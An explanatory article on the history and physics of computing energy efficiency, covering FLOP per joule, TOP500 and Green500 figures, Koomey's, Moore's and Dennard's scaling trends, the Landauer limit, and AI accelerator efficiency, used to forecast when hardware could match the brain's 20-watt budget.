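# The growth of computing performance per watt and whether it can match the brain

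## Speed, power and energy per operation

A computer's performance per watt is the number of operations it completes each second for each watt of power it draws. It has risen almost every year since 1946, and forecasters have extrapolated the trend to estimate when hardware will be as efficient as the human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings, as of November 2026, draws two million times as much.

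When machines will match the brain depends heavily on whether they must also match its power use. Doing as many operations per second as a brain is far harder on 20 watts than on tens of megawatts.

### Units and precision

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and supercomputer speeds are given in petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) and exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s).

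A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of using it, one joule per second. A 20-watt brain therefore uses 20 joules every second, or about 1.7 million joules a day. Dividing a computing rate by a power makes the seconds cancel:

(FLOP/s) ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

Performance per watt is the same quantity as operations per joule, and it doesn't measure how quickly a machine works. Its reciprocal is the energy per operation. A machine that does 50 billion FLOP/J uses 20 trillionths of a joule (20 picojoules) on each operation.

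The energy needed for a FLOP depends on its precision, the number of bits that represent each number. FP64, the traditional format of scientific computing, has 64 bits. FP16 has 16, and FP4 has four, enough to distinguish only 16 values. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move, so each operation uses less energy. A FLOP/J figure therefore means little without a stated precision.

The TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers published twice a year since 1993, fixes both the precision and the task. As TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains, each machine solves a dense system of *n* linear equations, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations in FP64, and its score is that count divided by the time taken. Ten million equations would take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or five minutes at 2.2 exaFLOP/s. The rules forbid shortcuts that would make the count misleading, such as using algorithms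 that need fewer multiplications, or solving the problem in low precision and refining the answer afterwards.

Linpack is an easy benchmark because it is so regular that processors rarely wait for data. On HPCG, a second benchmark with the irregular data access of many real applications, the fastest machine reaches 1% of its Linpack speed. TOP500 concedes that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

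### The fastest machine is not the most efficient

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten leading systems in November. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaFLOP/s at 42.22 megawatts. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, comes second with 1.809 exaFLOP/s at 29.69 megawatts. The divisions are easy to redo:

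- LineShine: 2.198 × 10^18 ÷ 4.222 × 10^7 ≈ 52 billion FLOP/J
- El Capitan: 1.809 × 10^18 ÷ 2.969 × 10^7 ≈ 61 billion FLOP/J

LineShine is 22% faster and draws 42% more power, so El Capitan gets about 17% more computing out of each joule.

Buying more of the same chips and more electricity increases performance but not efficiency, since doubling the number of identical chips doubles both the operations per second and the watts. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) provides a good natural experiment, because three machines on the list share one design, the HPE Cray EX255a with AMD's MI300A chips. The table compares them with LineShine and with KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse that leads the Green500, the companion ranking by efficiency.

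| Machine | Linpack speed (petaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Efficiency (billion FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 42.22 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan (EX255a) | 1,809 | 29.69 | 60.9 |
| HPC7 (EX255a) | 571.5 | 8.74 | 65.4 |
| Portage (EX255a) | 24.5 | 0.37 | 66.3 |
| KAIROS | 3.05 | 0.046 | 73.3 |

El Capitan is 74 times as fast as Portage but about 8% less efficient. TOP500 notes that among systems that use the same technology, smaller ones tend to be more efficient. KAIROS, the most efficient system of all, ranked 445th for speed in June.

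(A reader who divides KAIROS's speed by its power will get about 66, not 73.3. The efficiency is the one TOP500 publishes, and the columns presumably do not all come from the same run. For LineShine and El Capitan the published numbers agree with the division.)

A difference of one or two percent between machines could easily be an artefact of measurement. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three quality levels. At the lowest, a site may measure power on part of the machine, extrapolate to the rest, and use a meter with an error of up to 5%. The measurement must include the compute nodes and the interconnect (the wires that carry data between them), but it can leave out separate storage. The 17% difference between El Capitan and LineShine is larger than meter error alone would explain.

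Precision matters far more than any of this. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks El Capitan first, at 16.7 exaFLOP/s, and LineShine only fourth, at 7.92, on a mixed-precision version of Linpack, which lets machines do much of the work with fewer bits. El Capitan's accelerators, chips built to do many similar calculations at once, have dedicated low-precision circuits, while LineShine has only ordinary processors. A SoftBank system with Nvidia's B200 accelerators ran 24 times as fast in mixed precision as in FP64. The mixed-precision ranking does not list power, so these speeds do not convert directly into FLOP/J.

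A machine's theoretical peak speed also differs from its measured speed. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine, 2.82 exaFLOP/s against 2.74, but a lower measured speed. Comparing one machine's peak with another's measured speed therefore introduces an error, even before either machine is compared with the brain.

### Two questions about the brain

Performance is efficiency multiplied by power:

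FLOP/s = FLOP/J × W

Matching the brain's performance at any power is a different problem from matching it at about 20 watts. If power is unlimited, performance can be raised with better chips or with more money, which buys more chips and more power. If power is fixed at 20 watts, only better efficiency can raise performance. At El Capitan's efficiency, 20 watts yields 1.2 trillion FLOP/s, about one part in 1.5 million of what the whole machine delivers.

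Estimates of the brain's operations per second differ by many orders of magnitude, and both answers depend on which one a forecaster picks. The relation *between* the answers does not. Call the performance gap the brain's operations per second divided by the machine's, and the efficiency gap the brain's operations per joule divided by the machine's. Then:

efficiency gap = performance gap × (machine's watts ÷ 20)

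El Capitan uses about 1.5 million times as much power as the brain. If the brain did exactly as many operations per second as El Capitan, the machine would still need to become 1.5 million times as efficient to do the same work on the brain's power budget.

### From a ratio to a number of years

If a quantity doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting that factor equal to the gap and solving for *t* gives the two formulas behind nearly every forecast of this kind:

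doublings = log₂(ratio)

years = doublings × doubling time

A thousandfold gap is log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings. If each takes two years, the gap closes in about 20 years.

The same arithmetic applied to El Capitan's factor of 1.5 million gives 20.5 doublings. These would take 41 years at two years per doubling, or 33 years at 1.6 years per doubling, the rate Koomey's law describes for computations per unit of energy in the second half of the twentieth century. Both figures are illustrations of the formula, since nothing so far establishes which doubling time holds today.

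Errors in the estimate of the brain affect the forecast only logarithmically. A tenfold error shifts it by log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or under seven years at a two-year doubling time, and a thousandfold error shifts it by about twenty years. The wait is directly proportional to the doubling time, however, so a 50% longer doubling time makes the wait 50% longer. Comparing figures measured at different precisions can also distort the trend. If someone compared an FP64 figure from one year with a mixed-precision figure from a later one, SoftBank's 24-fold speedup would look like 4.6 doublings, or about nine years of progress on a two-year trend.

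### What Moore's law counts

The best-known doubling time in computing belongs to a different quantity. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing about manufacturing cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point too many chips come out defective, and the cost per component rises again. At any time there is a cheapest number of components per chip. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, put it at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He expected 65,000 by 1975. (From 50, that is 10.3 doublings in ten years.)

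Ten years later, Moore, by then at Intel, analysed the causes of the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He reported that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface, and he thought this could contribute at most another factor of four. With this source of growth nearly used up, he expected the pace to slow to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year" by the end of the decade. This two-year doubling is now called Moore's law. The 18-month figure often attributed to Moore comes from David House, an Intel colleague, who was talking about chip performance.

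Neither of Moore's statements is about speed or energy. Doubling a chip's area can double its component count without reducing the energy each component uses, so at least one of his three factors contributes nothing directly to FLOP/J. Moore discussed heat in 1965 and argued that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area. But that is a separate claim about how transistors behave when they shrink, later made exact as Dennard scaling, and it could fail while the component count kept doubling. A forecaster who uses Moore's two years as the doubling time for efficiency is assuming that efficiency grows at the same rate as component count.

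### The Landauer limit

The doubling formula contains no ceiling, and will happily produce a date for any ratio at all. Physics does contain one, at least for computers that work in the usual way. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat that a computer releases when it erases one bit:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

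Resetting a bit to 0 releases heat if no record of its value exists elsewhere. The bit could have held 0 or 1, so the reset turns two possible states into one. The microscopic laws of physics never do this to a complete, isolated system. Different states always lead to different later states, which is why the motion could in principle be run backwards. The difference between the bit's two starting states must therefore remain outside the bit, in the motions of the surrounding atoms. In terms of entropy, which measures how many microscopic states are possible, the bit loses k_B ln 2 and its surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this requires the surroundings to receive at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat.

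Ordinary computers constantly erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the founding paper on the subject, argued that computing machines inevitably contain steps like this, with no unique inverse, and that each one generates heat of the order of k_B × T.

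This minimum energy applies to discarding information, not to every operation, although physicists believed for a while in a minimum per operation. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that in the 1950s it seemed natural to assume that every elementary logic step required about k_B × T of energy, and that the idea came out of casual discussions at the blackboard. A computer that never discarded information would have no such minimum per step, and reversible computing tries to take advantage of this.

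The Landauer limit also applies per bit erased, while FLOP/J counts whole operations. El Capitan uses about 16 picojoules per FP64 operation, nearly six billion times the limit for a single bit. The room for improvement is smaller than that, because a conventional processor erases many bits in each such operation, and how many depends on the circuit.

### The order of the forecast

A forecast of when machines will match the brain goes through these steps, and a careless choice in the first one spoils all the rest:

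1. Fix the measure: which operation, at what precision, at peak or measured speed, for a chip alone or for a whole machine.
2. Read the historical record in that measure, for today's best value and for the doubling time.
3. Choose a figure for the brain's operations per second, and divide it by 20 watts to get operations per joule.
4. Divide the brain's figures by the machine's, which gives a performance gap and an efficiency gap.
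5. Convert each gap into doublings and then into years, with the doubling time that belongs to it. Performance and efficiency need not grow at the same rate, since builders can add watts.
6. Test the resulting dates. Earlier forecasts of the same kind have had time to succeed or fail. Then ask how many more doublings conventional silicon can deliver, and whether molecular-scale or reversible designs could supply the rest.

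## The record from 1946 to the 2010s and why it slowed

Koomey's law rests on a single data set of several dozen computers, from ENIAC, announced in February 1946, to the laptops and servers of 2009. Koomey, Berard and colleagues, in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), calculated how many computations each machine could do per kilowatt-hour of electricity and found that the number doubled about every 1.6 years. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) called the finding "Koomey's law", after the lead author, Jonathan Koomey of Stanford University.

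By then the trend had already been slower for about a decade. Koomey noticed this only later, when he looked at the years after 2000 separately. The trend slowed mainly because chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank their transistors.

### Building the series

Speed is harder to measure than power, because no single test has run on both a 1950s mainframe and a modern laptop. Koomey and his co-authors relied on William Nordhaus of Yale, who had estimated the speed of more than 200 computers built since 1946. Nordhaus expressed them all in millions of computations per second, combining benchmarks in a way meant to reflect the growing complexity of the tasks people gave computers.

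Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, an earlier version of the study, list the speed and power of their machines, so anyone can redo the division:

computations per kWh = computations per second × 3,600 ÷ kilowatts

- ENIAC (1946): 18.2 × 3,600 ÷ 150 ≈ 437
- Dell Latitude E6400 laptop (2009): 1.33 × 10^10 × 3,600 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 1.54 × 10^15

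The laptop did about 3.5 trillion times as much computing per kilowatt-hour as ENIAC. That is 41.7 doublings in 63 years, or one every 1.51 years. ENIAC used about 8,200 joules per computation, and the laptop used about two billionths of a joule.

Koomey and his coauthors included only computers whose power draw someone had measured. The rating printed on a computer's power supply is typically two to three times what the machine draws, and an error that large in only some decades would distort the trend. The early figures come mostly from surveys that Martin Weik compiled for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories between 1955 and 1964. Koomey metered a Commodore 64 and an Apple IIe himself, at Microsoft's computer archives. Each measurement had to be at full load, which for some recent PCs meant opening 15 browser windows in rapid succession.

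Some of the figures are partly estimated. For a handful of PCs from around 2001, only idle power was available, so the study added 20 watts, the median difference between idle and full load in another set of measurements from that year. Some machines were also missing from Nordhaus's list. The study estimated their speeds by taking a similar machine on the list and multiplying its speed by the ratio of the two machines' scores on another benchmark, often a theoretical rating. In a check on six machines that also had scores from real tests, the theoretical rating gave speeds between 8% lower and 20% higher, and a 20% error is only about a quarter of a doubling.

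### The doubling times

To use all the machines and not just the first and last, Koomey and colleagues fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour against the year. The slope was 0.440 per year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.440 ≈ 1.57 years. They repeated the fit for shorter periods. The ranges in the table are their 95% confidence limits on the slope, converted to doubling times in years.

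| Period | Machines | Doubling time (years) | 95% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2009, all machines | 76 | 1.57 | 1.53–1.62 |
| 1946–1958, vacuum tubes | 10 | 1.35 | 0.94–2.40 |
| 1958–1963, change to transistors | 19 | 1.18 | 0.59 to over 400 |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 | 1.13–2.48 |
| 1981–2009, all machines | 45 | 1.53 | 1.44–1.63 |
| 1981–2009, PCs only | 31 | 1.49 | 1.39–1.61 |

The 2011 paper keeps the doubling times of 1.57 and 1.35 years but revises the one for personal computers to 1.52 years, now measured from 1975, the year the Altair 8800 kit came out.

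The paper describes rapid progress in the vacuum-tube era, even faster progress during the switch from tubes to transistors, and slower progress while engineers built computers from discrete transistors, each a separate component. The sample is too small to establish much of this. The range of plausible doubling times for the tube era easily includes the long-run average of 1.57 years. For the switch to transistors, the data are compatible with almost any rate, including practically no growth. The estimate for the period after 1963 rests on five machines, one of them the IBM PC of 1981, and its doubling time of 1.55 years is slow only compared with the two earlier periods.

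(Every period in the table has a shorter doubling time than the whole. That looks like a mistake but isn't one, because lines fitted to separate periods need not join up. The first home computers started well below the earlier trend. In 1982 the Commodore 64 did fewer computations per kilowatt-hour than the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976.)

The data do establish the average over six decades, which is rather odd because very different technologies produced it. Designers of tube computers cut power because heat made tubes unreliable, and because smaller tubes, lower currents and less capacitance (stored charge per volt) also made the machines faster. Chip designers cut power because they were packing transistors ever more closely and could not otherwise have cooled them. Since no single mechanism operated throughout the period, the past regularity is only weak evidence that the next technology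 will improve at the same rate.

### Scatter and omissions

Among computers in the sample from 1959 to 1961, the most efficient did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. The arrival of the transistor explains only part of this gap. Koomey and colleagues estimate that logic gates made from discrete transistors used about a tenth of the power of gates made from tubes. But the IBM 1620 of 1960 had no tubes and still did only 120,000 computations per kilowatt-hour, barely more than the 111,000 of the UNIVAC 1105, which had 8,200 tubes. Engineers were trying many ways to build a transistor computer, and some designs were much more efficient than others.

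In the 2000s the spread in efficiency among computers from the same year had narrowed to a factor of two or three, partly because the sample mixed types of computer. In 2009 the Dell laptop was three times as efficient as the least efficient server in the sample, a gap equal to about two and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. Comparing an old server with a new laptop therefore overstates the rate of improvement.

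The definition of a computation is a more serious weakness. A computation in Nordhaus's index is a blend of different kinds of work, not a FLOP, and AI Impacts says in its short summary of the trend, *Electrical efficiency of computing*, that it does not know how Koomey measured "computations". Nordhaus's index gives ENIAC 18 computations per second, while MIT Technology Review credits it with a few hundred calculations per second. If ENIAC's true figure on the laptop's scale were 300, the doubling time between the two machines would be 1.67 years instead of 1.51. The ambiguity therefore has a fairly small effect on the doubling time but a large one on the estimated efficiency of a given machine. The laptop's 430 million computations per joule cannot be compared directly with El Capitan's 61 billion FLOP per joule, so a forecaster needs another source for today's efficiency.

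The series also leaves out the large supercomputers on the TOP500 list, although it includes a few smaller ones and the Cray-1. For three PCs with powerful graphics chips, it includes the electricity those chips used but none of the calculations they did. That was reasonable when the chips only drew pictures, but it means the series doesn't cover the accelerators that now do most AI computing.

The series also leaves out idle power, because it describes computers at full load. Koomey and colleagues point out that servers in typical businesses run near full load only 5 to 15% of the time.

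### The slowdown after 2000

In 2011 Koomey and his coauthors wrote that they fully expected the improvement to continue, encouraged in part by Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that a hundred-billion-fold gain was theoretically possible. Koomey later explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not examined the years after 2000 in detail for that paper. When he did, using the same data, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period.

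Koomey did the re-analysis with Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD. *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey, 2015) first reported a doubling time of 2.7 years, and their fuller account in Electronic Design (2016) settled on about 2.6. They call the measure peak-output efficiency, meaning computations per kilowatt-hour at full load. AMD's figures for its processors from 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the line that Koomey had found in the older data.

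A rough check is possible with the machines listed in the 2009 version:

- Eight computers from 2001 have a geometric mean of 1.04 × 10^14 computations per kilowatt-hour.
- Five computers from 2009 have a geometric mean of 7.8 × 10^14.
- The ratio is 7.5, or 2.9 doublings in eight years, which makes one doubling every 2.7 years.

Excluding the one laptop in the 2009 group raises the doubling time to about 3.0 years. The sample is too small to give a precise figure, but both estimates are well above 1.57 years.

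Nobody saw the slowdown in 2009 because it was small compared with the range and scatter of the data. Between 2000 and 2009, efficiency would have grown 53-fold if it doubled every 1.57 years, and 11-fold if it doubled every 2.6 years. The shortfall is about a factor of five, on a chart that spans more than twelve orders of magnitude and where a typical machine already sat a factor of three or so above or below the fitted line. The high correlation (R² = 0.98) mostly reflects the huge range of the data, so it is very weak evidence about whether the last few years were still on trend.

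Koomey and Naffziger calculate that efficiency grows 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. This difference compounds, which makes long extrapolations unreliable. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) also reports a slowdown in a different group of machines, high-performance computers, whose maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023.

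### Efficiency in typical use

Koomey and Naffziger also found that designers had become much better at reducing the power computers draw while idle. This matters because most computers are idle nearly all the time. Using a standard laptop battery test as a guide, the two researchers estimated that computers run at full output only 1 to 2% of the time. An owner's electricity bill or battery life therefore depends mainly on idle power.

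To track this they defined typical-use efficiency. Ideally, it would be the number of computations a device does in a year divided by the electricity it uses. Nobody has agreed on a standard profile of a year's use, so they instead divided an index of the device's maximum computing output by an index of its average power over the year. This assumes that people use a faster computer for the same share of the time, and so get proportionally more work out of it.

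On this measure, the efficiency of AMD's notebook processors doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. For servers, the Electronic Design article uses SPECpower, a public benchmark. Between 2009 and 2016, peak-output efficiency doubled every 2.9 years, while typical-use efficiency on the same machines doubled every 1.7 years.

The second server figure, however, divides the server's speed at *full* load by its power at 10% load. Halving the power a server draws when it is nearly idle roughly doubles this figure, even though no computation takes any less energy. The measure suits a laptop or an underused office server, but not a machine that computes around the clock and has hardly any idle time. Koomey and Naffziger note that large operators such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep their servers much busier, and that efficiency there was growing at rates comparable to the peak-output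 trend.

The gains from reducing idle power also run out. Once a computer draws almost nothing at rest, its energy use again depends on the short bursts of full activity, and typical-use efficiency can then grow no faster than peak-output efficiency. The paper projected that laptops would approach this point in the 2020s. The 2.6-year figure is the one to use for comparing hardware with a brain.

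### Why shrinking a transistor saves energy

The power that a CMOS chip spends on switching is:

P = activity × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance of the circuit, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. Activity is the fraction of the circuit that switches in a given cycle. Each wire and transistor gate fills with charge to represent a 1 and empties to represent a 0. The charge is C × V, and moving it through a voltage V takes C × V² of energy, all of which becomes heat. A chip repeats this f times a second.

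Dividing the power by the number of operations per second gives the energy per operation. The operations per second are also proportional to f, so the frequency cancels:

energy per operation = (switches per operation) × C × V²

Suppose a chipmaker shrinks every dimension by a factor of k. Capacitance, C, is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. If the voltage, V, also falls by k, the energy per switch, which is proportional to CV², falls by k × k² = k³.

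Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out these rules in a 1974 paper, which appears in full in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The rules appealed to chipmakers because the heat stayed manageable. Smaller transistors also switch k times faster, and k² times as many fit into the same area. Power per unit of area is therefore multiplied by k² for the number of transistors, k for the speed and 1/k³ for the energy per switch, which leaves it unchanged. A new generation of chips could have twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without getting hotter.

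If the voltage stays fixed, only the capacitance improves. Energy per switch then falls by a factor of k instead of k³, and power per unit area rises by a factor of k².

These factors translate directly into doubling times. A generation of chips traditionally halves the area of a transistor, so k = √2 ≈ 1.4, and a new generation arrived about every two years:

- Voltage falls with size: k³ ≈ 2.8 per generation, or 1.5 doublings in two years, which gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years.
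- Voltage fixed: k ≈ 1.4 per generation, or half a doubling in two years, which gives a doubling time of 4 years.

The observed 1.5 to 1.6 years before 2000 is close to the first figure, but Dennard scaling is not a neat explanation for Koomey's law, because voltage did not always fall in proportion to transistor size. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that microprocessors stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Manufacturers kept that voltage so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because they were replacing an older transistor technology, nMOS, with CMOS, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. From the mid-1990s the voltage fell in proportion to size, until it was a little over 1 volt.

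Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) report in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that over many generations voltage fell only with the square root of the transistor's length. In that case, when the length shrinks by a factor of k, V² falls by k, the energy per switch falls by k², and efficiency doubles every two years. Shrinking accounts for most of the improvement before 2000, and the change to CMOS must have supplied a good part of the rest.

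### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get over the gate's energy barrier. This leakage current flows even when the transistor is doing nothing useful.

The number of electrons that get over the barrier depends exponentially on the ratio of its height to the thermal energy. Expressed as a voltage, the thermal energy is kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. This is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Shrinking a transistor does not lower its temperature, so this voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks. Dennard noted the problem in the 1974 paper, but it did no harm as long as thresholds were high enough to keep leakage negligible.

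Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold at the temperatures at which chips run. If a threshold of 300 millivolts shrinks by a factor of 1.4 in each of two generations, it falls to about 150 millivolts, and each transistor leaks about 30 times as much.

The threshold voltage therefore had to stay roughly where it was, which limited how far designers could lower the supply voltage. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering only the supply voltage saves energy but slows the chip. Each earlier generation had both used less energy and run faster, but with a fixed threshold designers had to choose between the two.

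Horowitz and colleagues explain that designers accepted some leakage on purpose, because a lower threshold voltage allows the same speed at a lower supply voltage. Total power is lowest when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Once chips reached that point, lowering both voltages further would have increased leakage power by more than it reduced switching power.

Variation between transistors also kept voltages high. Factories cannot give every transistor exactly the intended threshold voltage, so designers have to allow for both leaky and slow ones. Dennard and colleagues calculated that a chip without these tolerances could run at a lower voltage and use half the energy per operation at the same speed. Random differences between the tiny transistors in on-chip memory made it unreliable at low voltage.

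Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range from 2000 to about 2005, and are sometimes later. Koomey says "2000 or so", while Rambus, a chip company, reports an industry consensus on 2005 to 2007. The disagreement is partly about which symptom marks the end. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltage reductions slow at the 180-nanometre generation for the fastest processors and at the next, 130 nanometres, for other chips. Dennard and colleagues say leakage became a significant part of total power one generation later, at 90 nanometres. The slowdown in efficiency fits the earlier dates better, as one would expect if it followed the slowdown in voltage reductions.

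### Why clock speeds levelled off

Dennard's rules give a 1.4-fold increase in clock speed per generation, but Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speed had roughly doubled each time. The rest of the increase came from design, especially deeper pipelines, which split each instruction into more and shorter steps so that the clock can run faster. The extra speed required more power, and between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s power per unit of chip area rose about 30-fold, although voltage was falling for part of that time.

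Once voltage stopped falling, chips became very hard to cool at higher frequencies. If transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4, run 1.4 times faster and keep the same voltage, the power per unit of area doubles with each generation. If the clock speed stays constant, it still grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation, which soon becomes a problem unless some of the transistors are idle at any moment.

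Slower growth in clock speed limited the performance of a single processor, but it did not by itself reduce efficiency growth, since frequency cancels out of the energy per operation. If anything, it helped efficiency, because a chip that does not have to run as fast as possible can run at a lower voltage.

### What kept efficiency rising

With a fixed voltage, efficiency should have doubled only every 4 years, but it actually doubled every 2.6. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 every two-year generation, while shrinking transistors alone accounted for a factor of 1.4. Something else contributed about 20% per generation.

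Multiple cores were one source of energy savings. A core is a complete processor, and from the mid-2000s chipmakers put several on each chip. Two cores at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, provided the work can be divided, and at half speed they can use a lower voltage. This can save a lot of energy because the last small gains in speed require so much of it. For a simple 90-nanometre logic gate, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small gain in speed takes about 60 times as much additional energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. They also compared commercial processors from the previous 20 years and found that, after adjusting for manufacturing technology, the energy per operation still differed more than tenfold. Designers had been using a lot of energy to increase speed, and multiple cores let them save some of it.

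Specialised circuits reduce the number of switches per operation. A general-purpose processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and move data before it does any arithmetic. A circuit built for one kind of task skips most of this. Horowitz and colleagues thought that reformulating a problem to need less computation could reduce the power for a task by orders of magnitude, more than any other method could. The reduction would apply only to that application.

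Power management reduces the waste. Clock gating stops the clock signal to parts of the chip that are not in use, so they no longer switch, and power gating cuts off their supply, which also stops leakage. Both save the most power when a computer is idle, which is why typical-use efficiency grew so quickly. They also help at full load, because even then some parts of the chip are not in use.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. The voltage also did not abruptly stop falling. Horowitz and colleagues say it was falling "slowly, if at all", and a reduction of only 7 to 9% per generation would be enough to produce the whole 20%.

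Parallel designs did not fully restore the old rate, though a 2006 projection suggested they might. Dennard and colleagues projected that two more generations of shrinking could cut the energy per operation about sevenfold, if designers kept processor speed constant and used the improvement to lower the voltage. Over four years that would be a doubling of efficiency every 1.4 years, as fast as any in Koomey's record. They assumed that manufacturers would solve the variation in thresholds, and they warned that circuits dominated by long wires would gain less. At the measured rate of one doubling every 2.6 years, efficiency improved about threefold in four years. Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, concluded that multiple cores and similar tricks could not keep up the historical rate "because of the underlying physics".

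## The record since the 2010s for AI chips and supercomputers

Koomey's series does not cover AI accelerators. The usual source for their efficiency is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch has published two estimates of how long efficiency takes to double, one of three years and one of two. But the record on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, rose by less than 1% between November 2024 and November 2026. These figures could all be right, because they cover different machines at different numerical precisions.

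### Two years or three

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J) double every 3.0 years for machine-learning accelerators and every 2.7 years for GPUs (graphics processing units) in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Growth of 40% a year multiplies efficiency by 29 over a decade, compared with 10 for a doubling every 3.0 years.

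The 2023 study used two samples. The larger has 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, mostly models that AI researchers rarely used. The smaller has 47 chips from 2010 to 2023 that appeared in notable machine-learning experiments, including Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Epoch divided each chip's peak speed by its thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. The 3.0-year figure comes from 43 of the 47 chips and has a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.3 years, so it is close to the result for the larger sample. The machine-learning chips were more efficient on average but did not improve any faster.

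Both doubling times are for FP32, the 32-bit number format that most consumer graphics relies on, so a chip from 2006 can be compared with one from 2021. But AI chip designers have put much of their effort into shorter formats, and FP32 figures leave out most of the resulting gains.

The 2024 estimate covers only the leading chips and uses their FP16 efficiency on tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices. By this measure, Nvidia's H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J and Meta's in-house MTIA chip 2.1 × 10^12. The best chips may improve at a different rate from the average chip, and newer formats add further gains. The change in format alone could account for the disagreement. For example, if efficiency at a fixed precision doubles every three years, it doubles four times in twelve years. If the series starts with FP32 chips and ends with chips running FP16 on tensor cores, the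 switch adds a factor of about eight, or three more doublings. That makes seven doublings in twelve years, or one every 1.7 years.

In late 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave growth in performance per watt of roughly 40% a year, which is a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI had expanded its hardware database to over 180 accelerators in the meantime, so this is the current rate for leading AI hardware. The rate does not hold numerical precision fixed, and forecasters cannot safely extend it for decades.

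The 2023 study also found that peak speed at FP32 doubled every 2.3 years, while efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, which implies that newer chips drew more power. At those rates, rated power would double about every ten years (1/2.3 − 1/3.0 ≈ 0.10 doublings a year). Epoch saw no clear trend when it plotted rated power directly, although the chip with the highest rated power in its sample was the recent H100, at about 700 watts.

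### What fewer bits contribute

The table gives the H100's efficiency in each format for which Epoch AI reports a speed, with two other chips for comparison. The speeds are for dense matrices, where the chip multiplies every number. Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

| Chip | Format | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Rated power (W) | Peak efficiency (billion operations/J) |
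|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40 | FP32 | 90 | 300 | 302 |
| Nvidia H100 | FP32 | 66 | 700 | 94 |
| Nvidia H100 | TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 700 | 707 |
| Nvidia H100 | FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 700 | 1,414 |
| Nvidia H100 | INT8, tensor cores | 1,980 | 700 | 2,829 |
| Meta MTIA | FP16, tensor cores | – | – | 2,100 |
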